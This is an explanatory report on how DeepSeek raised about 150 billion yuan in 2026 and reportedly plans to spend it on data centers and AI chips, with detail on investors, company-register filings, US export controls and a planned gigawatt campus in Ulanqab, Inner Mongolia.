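# How DeepSeek plans to spend its 2026 funding on data centers and chips

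## DeepSeek and the computing behind its models

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, in eastern China. It develops large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to answer questions, write and code on request. Liang Wenfeng founded and runs the company. Until 2026, Liang's investment fund financed it and, according to the only available account, it did most of its computing on rented machines. Both arrangements began to change that year. DeepSeek raised about 50 billion yuan in June and about twice that in the autumn. It has not published a breakdown of how it will spend the money, but journalists citing unnamed sources have reported that most will go to data centers, AI chips and a chip of DeepSeek's own design.

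### Who paid for DeepSeek

Liang's fund, High-Flyer, is a quantitative fund, which trades securities using mathematical models. In *510亿元！DeepSeek融资消息引关注，梁文锋为何选择了他们？*, an article for China's *National Business Daily*, 叶 (Ye Xiaodan, 2026) wrote that High-Flyer's assets under management passed 100 billion yuan in 2021, and that its profits let DeepSeek operate without investors, a sales push or pitches to anyone. But the 100 billion was mostly other people's money. A fund manager can spend only its fees and its share of the gains, which are a small fraction of what it manages. High-Flyer was a generous backer, but never one on the scale of Google or Microsoft.

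Investors who spoke to Ye thought Liang finally accepted outside investment because DeepSeek might not keep up with others' spending on its own funds. The investment bank Morgan Stanley had just raised its forecast of 2026 capital spending by the big American technology companies from $433 billion to $805 billion. DeepSeek's June round, worth about $7.4 billion at the exchange rate then, is less than 1 percent of the new forecast. The autumn round came to nearly $16 billion, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*.

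Jiang (2026) reported in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* that Liang was also the largest investor in the June round, with around 20 billion yuan. According to one of Jiang's sources, Liang told investors at an online meeting in May that DeepSeek would do whatever made its models more intelligent and had no interest in anything else. His stated goal is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches human capabilities. With that goal and so much of his own money in the company, Liang has good reason to put spending on computing ahead of making a profit.

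Someone in the computing-rental trade told Ye in June 2026 that DeepSeek still mainly rented its computing power, with part of the capacity in Inner Mongolia, in northern China. This claim comes from one anonymous source and doesn't include an exact share. In a rental, the landlord pays for the building, the power supply and usually the chips, and charges the tenant to use them. The tenant needs little capital but has to accept the landlord's machines, cooling and prices.

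### Training, inference and the machines that do them

A language model is a very long list of numbers called parameters, and training is the computation that sets them. A computer runs text through the model, measures how badly the model predicted the next token (a word or part of a word), shifts every parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Pretraining is the first and largest stage, and post-training then refines the result. In October, Shanghai Securities News quoted an industry analyst who believed that the models DeepSeek was training had passed 2 trillion parameters and expected most leading Chinese models to reach 5 to 8 trillion within a year. Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026) relayed the estimate. DeepSeek did not comment on the reports.

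Inference means running a finished model to answer requests. As a common rule of thumb, it takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Training takes about six, because the computer must also work out how to correct each parameter. A model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time therefore needs about 200 billion operations for every token it writes. DeepSeek's models use only some of their parameters for any one token, which reduces the computing needed for both training and inference. After training ends, inference continues for as long as people use the model, and the computing it needs grows with every new user.

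Nearly all of these operations are multiplications and additions on large grids of numbers, called matrices. An accelerator, which is what people usually mean by "AI chip", is a processor that does thousands of these operations at once, while an ordinary processor does a few. The American company Nvidia makes the best-known accelerators, and Huawei makes the Ascend line in China. Many accelerators can both train models and run them, while an inference chip is built only for running them. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) cites people familiar with the plan who say DeepSeek intends to use at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT accelerators at a single site.

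A processor has to fetch a model's parameters from memory before it can multiply anything, and the fetching is often harder than the arithmetic. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of memory chips stacked in layers right beside the processor and joined to it by a very wide connection. Nvidia's H200 accelerator has 141 gigabytes of HBM and can read 4.8 terabytes a second, so it can read its whole memory about 34 times a second. If a model filled that memory and needed every parameter for each token, one user would get at most 34 tokens a second, even with a faster processor. Operators ease this limit by answering many users in each pass through the memory, but they cannot remove it. The amount of memory also matters. At one byte per parameter, a model with 2 trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes, so it needs fifteen H200s just to hold it. HBM is in short supply in China, which is why it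 comes up so often in accounts of Chinese chips.

Engineers describe AI data centers by electrical power because power and cooling limit how many accelerators a site can run. A site that drew one gigawatt (a billion watts) continuously for a year would use 8.76 terawatt-hours. According to Newsroom America's *U.S. Closes Loophole on Chinese Access to Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a study in the journal *Nature Sustainability* estimated that all of America's hyperscale data centers, the very large ones, together use between 68 and 99 terawatt-hours a year. One gigawatt site at full load would use 9 to 13 percent of that amount. Real sites run below full load, and some of their power goes to cooling and other equipment, so the chips at a site planned for one gigawatt will draw less than that.

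### What US export controls allow and forbid

Exporters need a US license to sell advanced AI chips to China, and applications used to face a presumption of denial. In January 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved the Nvidia H200, the AMD MI325X and similar chips to case-by-case review but kept the presumption of denial for stronger chips (BIS, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). Under the conditions BIS set out in the Federal Register, a seller may ship no more than half as much of a product to China and Macau as it ships to American customers. The buyer must screen out unauthorized remote users, and independent testers in the United States must check the chips before export. BIS guidance of May 31 (2026) confirmed that the license requirement for advanced chips depends on where a company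 is headquartered, so a DeepSeek subsidiary in Singapore would need a license just as DeepSeek does in Hangzhou.

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent, in a third country, chips that nobody could legally sell to it, because BIS had held since 2009 that supplying computing power over a network is not an export (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). A rule in force since November 19, 2026 closes most of that gap. Suppliers now need a license for advanced chips if they know that a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the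 length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H200 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s. Data centers that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the same rule requires licenses for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Secretary sees a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion.

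The third restriction falls on foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. US rules cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so they apply to Taiwan's TSMC, the largest foundry company. Since January 2025, a foundry has had to presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is a restricted AI chip. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff, one way to rebut this presumption was to show that the finished chip had no HBM and stayed under a transistor limit, set at 35 billion for deliveries in 2027.

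The November rule takes that route away from Chinese designers. TSMC has since told staff to halt affected orders at 16 nanometers and below unless the customer has a US license, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters (*TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*, The Straits Times, 2026). Smaller numbers mean denser and more efficient chips, and most leading AI chips are at 7 nanometers or below. Chinese customers can generally still have chips made at 28 and 40 nanometers if these use neither HBM nor advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory closely. TSMC was still making 7-nanometer AI chips for some Chinese designers until November 19, another source told Reuters. Anyone in China who now wants a competitive accelerator made without a US license has to use a Chinese foundry such as SMIC, and the United States restricts sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to Chinese foundries.

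DeepSeek was already hiring for data centers in April, seven months before the November rule, and the one rental location that Ye's source named is inside China, so DeepSeek's wish for its own data centers was not a response to the rule. But the rule does make renting a worse fallback if construction goes badly.

### From renting to owning: the job advertisements of 2026

The first public sign of the change was DeepSeek's recruiting. In late April 2026 the company advertised jobs in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia, for senior data center operations engineers and senior delivery managers, who see equipment and buildings through from contractor to working use. By Ye's account, applicants were to manage a data center from project approval through construction to operation. The jobs paid 15,000 to 30,000 yuan a month, with fourteen months' pay a year, according to 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), in *融了500亿，梁文锋开始大搞基建了*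 (2026).

In early June, DeepSeek advertised on its website for a data center design and planning engineer. The financial site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn) reproduced much of the post in *DeepSeek开招土木老哥*. The engineer would help plan the campus and server halls and review the designs for power, cooling, racks and networks. The engineer would also assess newer methods such as liquid cooling and modular construction, write the standards for choosing equipment, and work with design institutes, suppliers and builders. DeepSeek set no minimum experience but had a separate track for people with more than seven years. It listed the chance to work on infrastructure "from MW to GW" (megawatts to gigawatts) as one of the job's attractions.

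These job advertisements deserve more weight than most press reports on DeepSeek's plans because DeepSeek wrote them. They are good evidence that in the spring of 2026 the company wanted its own staff to run data centers, and that by June it wanted someone to design them. The design job is stronger evidence that DeepSeek intends to build its own data centers. A company that rents servers may still employ operations staff, especially if it puts its own machines in another firm's building, but it has much less use for an engineer who lays out the campus and sets the standards for the power supply.

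The advertisements give almost no useful information about size, timing or money. The phrase "From MW to GW" spans a factor of a thousand and appears in a list of benefits to the applicant, not in a project description. In the same list, DeepSeek tells candidates that their decisions may affect tens of thousands of GPUs (graphics processors, the usual name for Nvidia-style accelerators) and hundreds of thousands of servers. AI servers commonly hold eight accelerators each, so an AI cluster would normally have more GPUs than servers. These figures are recruiting copy and are not a sound basis for calculations. The advertisements also don't show whether anyone took the job, whether the company had land or a grid connection, or whose chips it meant to install.

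Chinese commentators drew further conclusions from the job posts. Huxiu took the Ulanqab posts to mean that a large cluster there had already been delivered and was operating. Wallstreetcn took the June post to mean that construction was still in early planning. Both could be right if DeepSeek was running one facility, perhaps a rented one, while it planned another, but the posts don't show whether it was. Huxiu also noted that in May DeepSeek had advertised for a team to build a coding agent, a program that writes software with little supervision. It concluded that the new money would go to both infrastructure and products, though the posts don't show how the money would be divided.

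As the story spread, it looked better supported than it was, because the evidence was still one company's recruiting. On June 13, Amanda Liang (2026) reported it in English for the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES, in *DeepSeek hiring points to AI infrastructure ambitions beyond rented compute*, with the same three job titles that Huxiu had listed four days earlier.

In June, there was little evidence beyond the advertisements. A person involved in deals had told the Chinese magazine *Caijing* that DeepSeek had begun building its own server halls and planned to run them itself, but Ye could not get DeepSeek to confirm this. ServerNews' *DeepSeek построит собственный гигаваттный ИИ ЦОД во Внутренней Монголии* (2026) relayed a July 30 Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that DeepSeek was planning a one-gigawatt campus in Ulanqab. The city matched the April advertisements, and the capacity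 was at the top of the range in the June advertisement.

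## The 150 billion yuan and its reported uses

DeepSeek had already closed one funding round and started talks on a second when Bloomberg reported the Ulanqab plan at the end of July. The two rounds raised about 156.5 billion yuan in total, if the press figures are right, and China's company register now supports most of that amount. How DeepSeek will spend the money is much less certain.

### How the money came in

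The first round closed on June 16, 2026 and raised about 51 billion yuan. 动察Beating's *DeepSeek融资1000亿，距离上市更近一步* (2026), a commentary that Huxiu republished in October, has the fullest list of investors. Liang himself invested 20 billion yuan, the internet company Tencent about 10 billion, and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion. NetEase, JD.com, IDG Capital and the Beijing venture firm Monolith invested about 3 billion each, two smaller funds about 1.5 billion each, and the state's National AI Industry Investment Fund about 1 billion.

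Dongcha Beating puts DeepSeek's valuation at about 350 billion yuan before the new funding and nearly 400 billion after it. But the business outlet 第一财经 (Yicai, 2026), in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？31家出资方浮出水面*, puts the post-funding valuation at about 330 billion.

Talks on the second round began in mid-July with a target of at least 10 billion yuan. At the end of the month, DeepSeek told investors orally that it was pausing, reportedly because remarks from a closed investor meeting had leaked. Talks resumed more quietly in early August, with a target of 50 billion yuan and a valuation of 500 billion yuan before the new money. The target then rose to 80 billion and later to about 100 billion, but the valuation did not change.

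Bloomberg put the round at about 100 billion yuan on October 22. Dongcha Beating took that to mean the deal had closed. But according to China Newsweek's (中国新闻周刊) *1000亿，“砸”向梁文锋* (2026), foreign outlets reported that day that the deal was expected to close within days and that its terms could still change. A week later The Information reported 105.5 billion yuan from nearly 30 investors. The fullest Chinese summary of its article is *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), from the technology site Zhidongxi (智东西). The two totals hardly conflict, since Bloomberg gave a round number for a deal that may still have been open.

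The Information also reported that state investors supplied about 27 percent of the second round, compared with 2 percent of the first. In June the only state money was the AI fund's 1 billion yuan. In the autumn China Mobile, China Telecom, the investment banks CICC and CITIC Securities, and China Life joined it as investors, contributing 2 to 8 billion yuan each.

### What the company register shows

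On November 19 Chinese outlets reported that DeepSeek's operating company had a new shareholder, a partnership called Hangzhou Chengyan. *DeepSeek关联公司新增增值电信业务* (IT之家 [IT Home], 2026) dates the change to November 17. Chengyan had taken on 31 new partners and holds 17.265 percent of DeepSeek. DeepSeek's registered capital rose 21.1 percent, from 16.447 million to 19.919 million yuan.

The registered capital figures in the filing are in millions of yuan, not billions, and Yicai notes that the filing doesn't include the size of the round. Registered capital covers only the nominal value of shares, so anything investors pay above that doesn't appear in the register. Chengyan's registered contributions of 3.44 billion yuan are also nominal, and are about a thirtieth of what its partners reportedly paid. DeepSeek has not confirmed any amount.

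The 21.1 percent increase in registered capital is consistent with The Information's total. If DeepSeek was worth 500 billion yuan before the round, new shares equal to 21.1 percent of the old ones cost 105.5 billion, which is the figure The Information reported. A round of exactly 100 billion at the same valuation would have raised the registered capital by 20 percent. The Information published its figure more than two weeks before the filing, so it can't have derived the figure from it. The 500 billion valuation also comes from press reports, so the match doesn't prove the total, but it would be an odd coincidence.

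The same arithmetic casts doubt on the post-round valuation of 615.5 billion yuan that most outlets report. Adding 105.5 billion to 500 billion gives 605.5 billion, and the register fits this lower number. The extra 10 billion may be an error that outlets copied, or it may include something other than registered shares.

The partners' shares allow a second check. *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (科创板日报 [STAR Market Daily], 2026) lists the shares of all 31 partners, including Tencent's 9.5653 percent. If Tencent paid 10 billion yuan for its share, as The Information reported, the whole partnership put in about 104.5 billion, and the other partners' contributions can be calculated at the same rate. All amounts below are in billions of yuan.

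| Investor | June round, as reported | Share of Chengyan | Autumn sum this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 10 | 9.57% | 10.0 |
| CATL (three linked funds) | 5 | 9.57% | 10.0 |
| China Mobile | – | 7.65% | 8.0 |
| CITIC Securities | – | 7.65% | 8.0 |
| Monolith | 3 | 7.17% | 7.5 |
| China Life (linked fund) | – | 4.78% | 5.0 |
| IDG Capital | 3 | 3.32% | 3.5 |
| China Telecom | – | 2.87% | 3.0 |
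| NetEase | 3 | 2.39% | 2.5 |
| JD.com | 3 | – | – |

The Information had reported 7.5 billion yuan for Monolith and 10 billion yuan for CATL, and both figures match. The state share also matches. China Mobile, CITIC Securities, China Life, China Telecom, CICC's two funds and the National AI fund account for just under 26 percent of the round. Including a fund linked to SMIC, the state-owned foundry, brings the share to 27 percent.

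The National AI fund probably bought its new shares directly, as it had in June. It is not among Chengyan's partners, and The Information reported that it again invested about 1 billion yuan. According to 智东西's *千亿融资落地！梁文锋隔离个人份额，31家机构入局DeepSeek* (2026), Chengyan subscribed for 3.439 million yuan of the 3.471 million yuan increase in DeepSeek's registered capital. The remaining 32,000 yuan of registered capital would have cost about 0.98 billion yuan at the price everyone else paid, which is close to the fund's reported investment.

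The register matches some of the other reports less well. Dongcha Beating heard that Liang set a minimum of 5 billion yuan for investing directly in this round, but only six of the investors in Chengyan reached that amount. In June, *DeepSeek，终于接下了这500亿* (慢放, 2026) named the state investor as the fund that China set up for its semiconductor industry, but the July shareholder entries show the National AI fund instead.

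Liang's own 20 billion yuan is harder to trace. On April 27, before the first round, DeepSeek raised its registered capital from 10 million to 15 million yuan, and Liang took all of the new shares, raising his direct stake from 1 percent to 34 percent. After the June round his stake fell to about 31 percent, the dilution expected if others bought all the new shares. Liang may have paid the 20 billion for his April shares, or contributed it without receiving more shares. The register doesn't show which, or whether he has paid at all. Outside investors account for about 136.5 billion of the 156.5 billion yuan, and the only evidence for Liang's 20 billion is press reports.

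### Who decides how to spend it

Chengyan is a limited partnership, in which a general partner manages the partnership and votes its shares, while the limited partners supply the money and receive the returns. Liang owns 99 percent of Chengyan's general partner, a small company called Hangzhou Chengce. Chengce's share of the contributions fell from 83.33 percent to 0.0001 percent when the investors came in, but it still manages Chengyan. It also manages Hangzhou Chengli, the partnership that took in most of the outside money in June.

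Outside investors therefore have no vote in DeepSeek. *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026) confirms that the second round kept this rule. The exception in June was the National AI fund, which held its shares directly and had a 0.28 percent stake in July. First-round investors also agreed not to sell for five years unless DeepSeek lists its shares sooner. IT Home estimates Liang's combined direct and indirect stake after the second round at 67.42 percent.

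People familiar with the deal told STAR Market Daily that some investors had asked for better terms through their fund managers and were nearly always refused. DeepSeek also vetted the people behind the funds and turned at least one away. According to *DeepSeek融资中最低调的一笔钱，16.5亿元，来自一桌浙江实业家*, an article on the technology site TMTPost (钛媒体), investors got no due diligence report, though DeepSeek asked them to describe in writing what data and business cooperation they could offer.

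Unnamed investors are good sources for how much they paid, but much weaker sources for what Liang will buy in 2027. Those without voting rights can't vote to hold DeepSeek to a budget, and they may never have seen one. STAR Market Daily reports that investors received little material about the company.

### The missing budget

Reporters citing unnamed sources have described DeepSeek's plans for gigawatt-scale data centers, bulk purchases of AI chips and an inference chip optimized for its own models. According to the usual short account, most of the 150 billion yuan will go to these three projects, but no report from November 2026 has come to light that divides the money this way and attributes the information to a source.

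November's coverage was mostly about shareholders. Yicai, Zheng and IT Home all went through the register entries, but none of them said what DeepSeek will buy. The closest any report came was on October 22, when Dongcha Beating wrote that DeepSeek had never publicly broken down its spending but that, based on available information, the great bulk would still go to computing power. It then described the Ulanqab data center and the purchase of Huawei chips. It named no source for the claim about computing power, gave no amounts for either use and didn't mention an inference chip.

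Four days later, 山自 (2026), in *千亿All in，AI回报却为零*, linked the money directly to Ulanqab and 160,000 Huawei chips, and quoted Liang as calling the plan his biggest gamble. The article, also a commentary, gives no source for the allocation or the quotation, and again does not mention the inference chip.

The three projects come from separate reports. Bloomberg reported the campus in July, Reuters reported the inference chip on July 7, and the Huawei purchase comes from the report that TechNode relayed in September. According to TMTPost's *Deepseek决定自造“芯脏”* (2026), three people told Reuters that the chip project had begun about a year earlier and was still at an early stage. The Energy Mag's *DeepSeek Plans 1-Gigawatt AI Data Center in Inner Mongolia* covered both the campus and the chip project. The three-part version probably came from summaries like this one, when a list of projects was treated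 as a division of the money. That would also explain why an early-stage chip design appears next to a data center as if the two cost similar amounts.

Other accounts divide the spending differently. According to Global Times, Shanghai Securities News reported that the second round was meant to pay for model training, computing infrastructure and recruitment. Shanghai Securities News cited one person familiar with the matter for the higher target, but it isn't clear whether the same person described the uses. Training runs on accelerators, so the first two uses overlap heavily. Recruitment is the new item, and there is good reason to believe it, since ten of the nearly 300 authors on the April technical report for DeepSeek's V4 model had already left. Dongcha Beating, citing CNBC, says these departures convinced DeepSeek to seek outside money.

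DeepSeek also needed a share price for its staff, who held options that nobody could value while rivals were offering cash. Selling shares to outsiders gave the options a value. At the June price, a new employee pool of 5 percent was worth about 17.5 billion yuan on paper, at no upfront cash cost to DeepSeek. The size of the two rounds is therefore a poor guide to the construction budget, since DeepSeek would have had a reason to sell shares even without a data center to build.

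According to Zhidongxi's account of a report in The Information, DeepSeek doubled its target partway through the second round because Nvidia's best chips were getting more expensive in China and because it wanted a reserve in case the AI boom collapses. Two people with knowledge of the matter provided the price figures. The first reason suggests that DeepSeek still expects to buy Nvidia hardware, although the October commentaries connected the money mainly with Huawei.

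The second reason is hard to reconcile with any claim that DeepSeek has already assigned the money, because a company hopes not to draw on a crash reserve any time soon. The increase from the 50 billion yuan target to the final 105.5 billion is about a third of everything DeepSeek has raised. If DeepSeek kept all of that increase in reserve, it could still spend "most" of the total on computing, but it would have closer to 100 billion yuan available than 150 billion.

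TMTPost's *DeepSeek千亿融资曝光* (2026) reports that DeepSeek spent 11 billion yuan on AI infrastructure from January to July, the only available figure for what it has already spent, but gives no source. Revenue in those months was about 475 million yuan and the net loss a little over 700 million. Spending can exceed revenue and losses by that much if most of it goes on equipment, because accountants spread that cost over several years. If the figure is right, computing was already by far DeepSeek's largest expense before the second round closed. Together with the job advertisements, this makes Dongcha Beating's unsourced judgement believable.

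Only one entry in the register bears on how DeepSeek might use the money. IT Home reports that on November 24 DeepSeek added two classes of telecommunications services to its registered business, along with the import and export of goods and technology. One class covers services based on physical facilities, including machine rooms, network nodes and bandwidth. DeepSeek needs a license before it can offer these services, and Chinese companies often register activities that they never take up. The entry could mean that DeepSeek plans to run data centers and buy equipment abroad, or only that it wants to keep those options open.

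## The gigawatt data center in Inner Mongolia

The Ulanqab campus is the most expensive project that reporters have linked to DeepSeek. Most of what they know about it comes from one Bloomberg article published on July 30, 2026. Later coverage has named a probable chip supplier and added a great deal about the city, but very little about the site itself.

### What Bloomberg reported

*DeepSeek拟在内蒙古建设大型AI数据中心 增加1吉瓦算力* (凤凰网 [Phoenix], 2026) cites Bloomberg's sources as saying that DeepSeek wants to add one gigawatt of capacity in Ulanqab, about 350 kilometers northwest of Beijing, by building a new facility and leasing capacity from other companies. Two of the sources said DeepSeek was pushing to have at least part of the capacity running by the end of 2027 or early 2028. It was unclear which chips DeepSeek would use, and the company did not reply to a request for comment.

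The date is better supported than the size. The Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社, in *DeepSeek擬在內蒙古建大型AI數據中心* (2026), attributes the gigawatt figure to one unnamed person. It is also unclear whether the gigawatt includes leased capacity. Phoenix's wording suggests that the leased capacity is additional, but Liu Xihe (刘溪禾, 2026), in *当乌兰察布遇见DeepSeek*, a commentary on Huxiu, took the figure to include both owned and leased capacity. If Liu is right, DeepSeek could own much less than a gigawatt.

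Neither Phoenix nor ServerNews gives the project's cost, any phases after that first date, or the name of the company that would own the land and buildings. ServerNews also wrongly places Ulanqab northeast of Beijing.

DeepSeek provided one piece of evidence for the size in a job advertisement that Bloomberg cited in July, telling applicants they would help build AI infrastructure, including a gigawatt-scale campus. This may be a loose paraphrase of the June post, which used the phrase "from MW to GW". The job could be in Hangzhou, Beijing or Inner Mongolia, so the advertisement doesn't establish that the gigawatt-scale campus is the one in Ulanqab.

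No Chinese company runs a data center close to this size today. The research group Epoch AI estimates the power of large AI sites from satellite images of their cooling equipment. *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates 221 megawatts for the computers at a campus of the data center operator VNET, rising to 700 in the third quarter of 2027. *Huawei Horinger* (2026) gives 170 megawatts now and 351 in early 2028 for Huawei's site near Hohhot, the regional capital. If VNET can add nearly 500 megawatts in about a year at an existing campus, DeepSeek could plausibly have a few hundred by early 2028. A full gigawatt by then is unlikely, and Bloomberg's sources didn't promise one.

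### Signs of progress since July

On August 8, Global Times wrote in *Envision, DeepSeek's Ulanqab pivot taps China's energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) that DeepSeek was "reportedly" planning the site. By September 1, the Japanese site of the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, was stating as fact in *AIの未来を照らす中国西部の風力・太陽エネルギー* (人民網, 2026) that DeepSeek had put its June funding directly into a small city in Inner Mongolia. Chinese state media have good access to local officials, but the article cites no source for this and may only repeat Bloomberg's story without attribution.

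The only substantial new detail came in early September, when Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek was preparing a large order of Huawei chips for the site. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* repeats the timetable and notes that DeepSeek has not confirmed the plan.

On October 12, one development zone in Ulanqab had 22 computing projects under construction and nearly 30,000 workers, according to Phoenix's *北方小城化身中国最热AI工地！近3万建设工人 Deepseek梁文锋在此砸下400亿* (2026). The article still describes DeepSeek's site as a plan. *DeepSeek Ulanqab*, an entry in the industry directory Data Center Map, also lists it as planned, at an undisclosed location. In late August, five data center developers signed agreements with one district of the city for a combined 6.3 gigawatts. DeepSeek was not one of them, but any of the five could be building a data center for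 DeepSeek to rent.

News coverage has not identified any land grant, energy review or environmental approval that names DeepSeek. Other companies do appear in such documents, and Liu cites an April filing for a 2.45 billion yuan extension to Alibaba's data center in the city. But a search for DeepSeek's name could easily miss its project, because the company may be using a subsidiary with a different name, as TikTok's owner ByteDance does in Ulanqab with Yanbei Zhiwei Technology. The lack of a filing in DeepSeek's name is therefore weak evidence that the project doesn't exist, though it leaves outsiders unable to check the project's progress.

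There is better evidence that DeepSeek already uses computers in Ulanqab. Liu found that the city's data bureau lists DeepSeek, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu among the companies with model-training projects there, and that an article on the city government's website treated DeepSeek's arrival as settled. Liu concludes that DeepSeek has probably been using other companies' server halls, which fits what Ye's source said about renting in Inner Mongolia. Liu's findings also support Huxiu's reading of the April job advertisements over CnTechPost's. Huxiu took them to mean that a cluster was already running there, while CnTechPost's *DeepSeek plans Inner Mongolia data center ahead of new AI model launch* (2026) took them as a sign of a new building.

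### Why Ulanqab

Ulanqab's average temperature is 4.3°C, so operators can cool servers with outside air instead of chillers (large refrigeration machines) for about ten months of the year. The city is also windy. Wind and solar farms generated 47 percent of its electricity in 2025, according to *梁文锋的500亿，投向一座北方小城* (投中网 [ChinaVenture], 2026).

Electricity is cheap there, although published prices often differ in whether they include the fee for carrying it. Only prices that include this fee are useful for comparing cities. ChinaVenture gives about 0.358 yuan per kilowatt-hour for some Ulanqab data centers and 0.6 to 0.7 yuan for industrial customers in eastern China. The table applies these prices to a one-gigawatt site running at 90 percent load, which uses 7.88 billion kilowatt-hours a year. It also includes the lowest price Liu found for power sent over a private line from a wind or solar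 farm.

| Supply | Yuan per kWh | Yearly bill (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Private line from wind and solar farms | 0.28 | 2.2 |
| Delivered price at some Ulanqab data centers | 0.358 | 2.8 |
| Industrial customers in eastern China | 0.60–0.70 | 4.7–5.5 |

A data center in Ulanqab saves roughly 2 to 3 billion yuan a year compared with one in an eastern city. *什么是乌兰察布？* (华商韬略, 2026) estimates that it saves only about 500 million compared with northern Hebei, a rival location next to Beijing. Chen, in *Ulanqab Turns Into China's Top AI Data Center Hub*, quotes an Alibaba manager who put the yearly saving at 5 billion yuan, and Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026) applies that number to a gigawatt site. This can't be right at normal prices, because the whole electricity bill in Ulanqab is only about 3 billion yuan, so the other city would have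 to charge more than 0.9 yuan per kilowatt-hour. The 5 billion figure may be 500 million with a zero added by mistake.

Liu argues that the ownership of the grid matters more than the weather, since Ulanqab was just as cold in 2013, when Huawei signed the first data center deal there. Two companies owned by the central government run almost all of China's grid, but in western Inner Mongolia the grid company belongs to the regional government. When a wind farm supplies a data center over a private line, the data center avoids grid fees and surcharges, and the grid company loses that income. In most of China, a local government that wants such a project has to persuade a grid company it doesn't control, whereas in western Inner Mongolia the regional government can decide to accept the loss.

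Liu's evidence is that 37 of the 42 AI computing projects Inner Mongolia added in the first half of 2026 went to three cities on the western grid. The east of the region got almost none, even though it has similar wind and cold and one of its cities, Chifeng, is slightly closer to Beijing. But the grid is not the only difference, because by 2026 the western cities had also hosted data centers for a decade and had the fiber, contractors and trained staff that came with them.

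Ulanqab is also close enough to Beijing that engineers in DeepSeek's office there can reach the site in about two hours by train. Liu expects a gigawatt campus to need two or three years of construction and adjustment, with something going wrong every day. The short distance matters less for data, which takes about 4.2 milliseconds to travel to Beijing and back. Training runs for weeks without a user waiting, and a user of a finished model wouldn't notice the delay.

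National policy also favors Inner Mongolia. In February 2022, China began building eight national computing hubs under its "East Data, West Computing" program, according to China Daily. The program aims to put data centers in the west, where there is land and power, to serve users in the crowded east. Inner Mongolia is one of the hubs, and Ulanqab is in the part designated for early development. The program started slowly. It had attracted 43.5 billion yuan of direct investment by 2024, according to *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025), and ServerNews notes that some western data centers stood idle and struggled to sell their capacity.

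Ulanqab alone now has more than 500 billion yuan of signed projects. In June 2026, the investment bank Goldman Sachs counted 12.5 gigawatts of data center commitments there but only about 1.2 gigawatts in operation, according to Huxiu's *我的五线老家成了"Token之都"* (2026).

### What a gigawatt site needs

The developer first needs construction land, which Chinese governments ration through quotas. *乌兰察布，DeepSeek在这寻找最便宜的Token* (IT时报 [IT Times], 2026), which Huxiu republished, cites an *Economic Observer* finding that some signed projects in Ulanqab were waiting for their quotas.

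The grid connection has to deliver power at high voltage, because the current needed for a given amount of power falls as the voltage rises. At 220,000 volts, a common level for Chinese transmission lines, a gigawatt takes about 2,600 amperes. At the 10,000 volts of an ordinary industrial connection, it would take nearly 58,000 amperes, which would require an impractical amount of copper. A site this large also needs at least two separate lines, so that one fault doesn't shut down the whole site.

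Substations on the campus lower the voltage in stages. The large transformers handle perhaps 240 megawatts each, so the site needs about five, plus a spare. Smaller transformers beside each hall then lower the voltage to a few hundred volts.

When the main power supply fails, backup batteries take over within milliseconds and carry the load for a few minutes while diesel generators start. Larger batteries store wind and solar power for use during hours when there is too little of either.

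Zhongjin Data opened a smaller data center in Ulanqab in July 2025. According to IT Times, it has 300 megawatts of wind and solar capacity, 45 megawatts of storage, its own substation and a private line. At full production the wind and solar farms should supply 848 million kilowatt-hours a year, about 70 percent of what the data center uses. A gigawatt site at 90 percent load would need 6.5 times as much capacity to reach the same share, or nearly 2 gigawatts of wind and solar and about 290 megawatts of storage. That much wind and solar would equal around a tenth of all the renewable capacity Ulanqab had at the end of 2025. The remaining 30 percent of the site's power would come from the grid, and 斯凯 (2026) points out in *乌兰察布：五千亿算力投资，谁赚了？谁扛了？* that round-the-clock computing there still depends on coal plants when the wind drops.

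Almost all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat, so the cooling system has to remove heat about as fast as the chips draw power. Engineers measure a site's overhead with power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total energy the site uses divided by the energy its computers use. A site with no overhead would have a PUE of 1. If DeepSeek's campus draws one gigawatt and has a PUE of 1.2, the computers get about 833 megawatts, and the other 167 go to cooling, power conversion and lighting. With a PUE of 1.5, the computers would get only about 667 megawatts.

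China Daily's *31 data centers settle in 'Grassland Cloud Valley'* (2024) gives Ulanqab's PUE as below 1.26, while Huxiu's *二十年前的大危机，让这个北方小城拿到了AI时代的大结果* (2026) puts the achievable figure below 1.2. Both articles promote the city's advantages, and a new site may take time to reach these figures.

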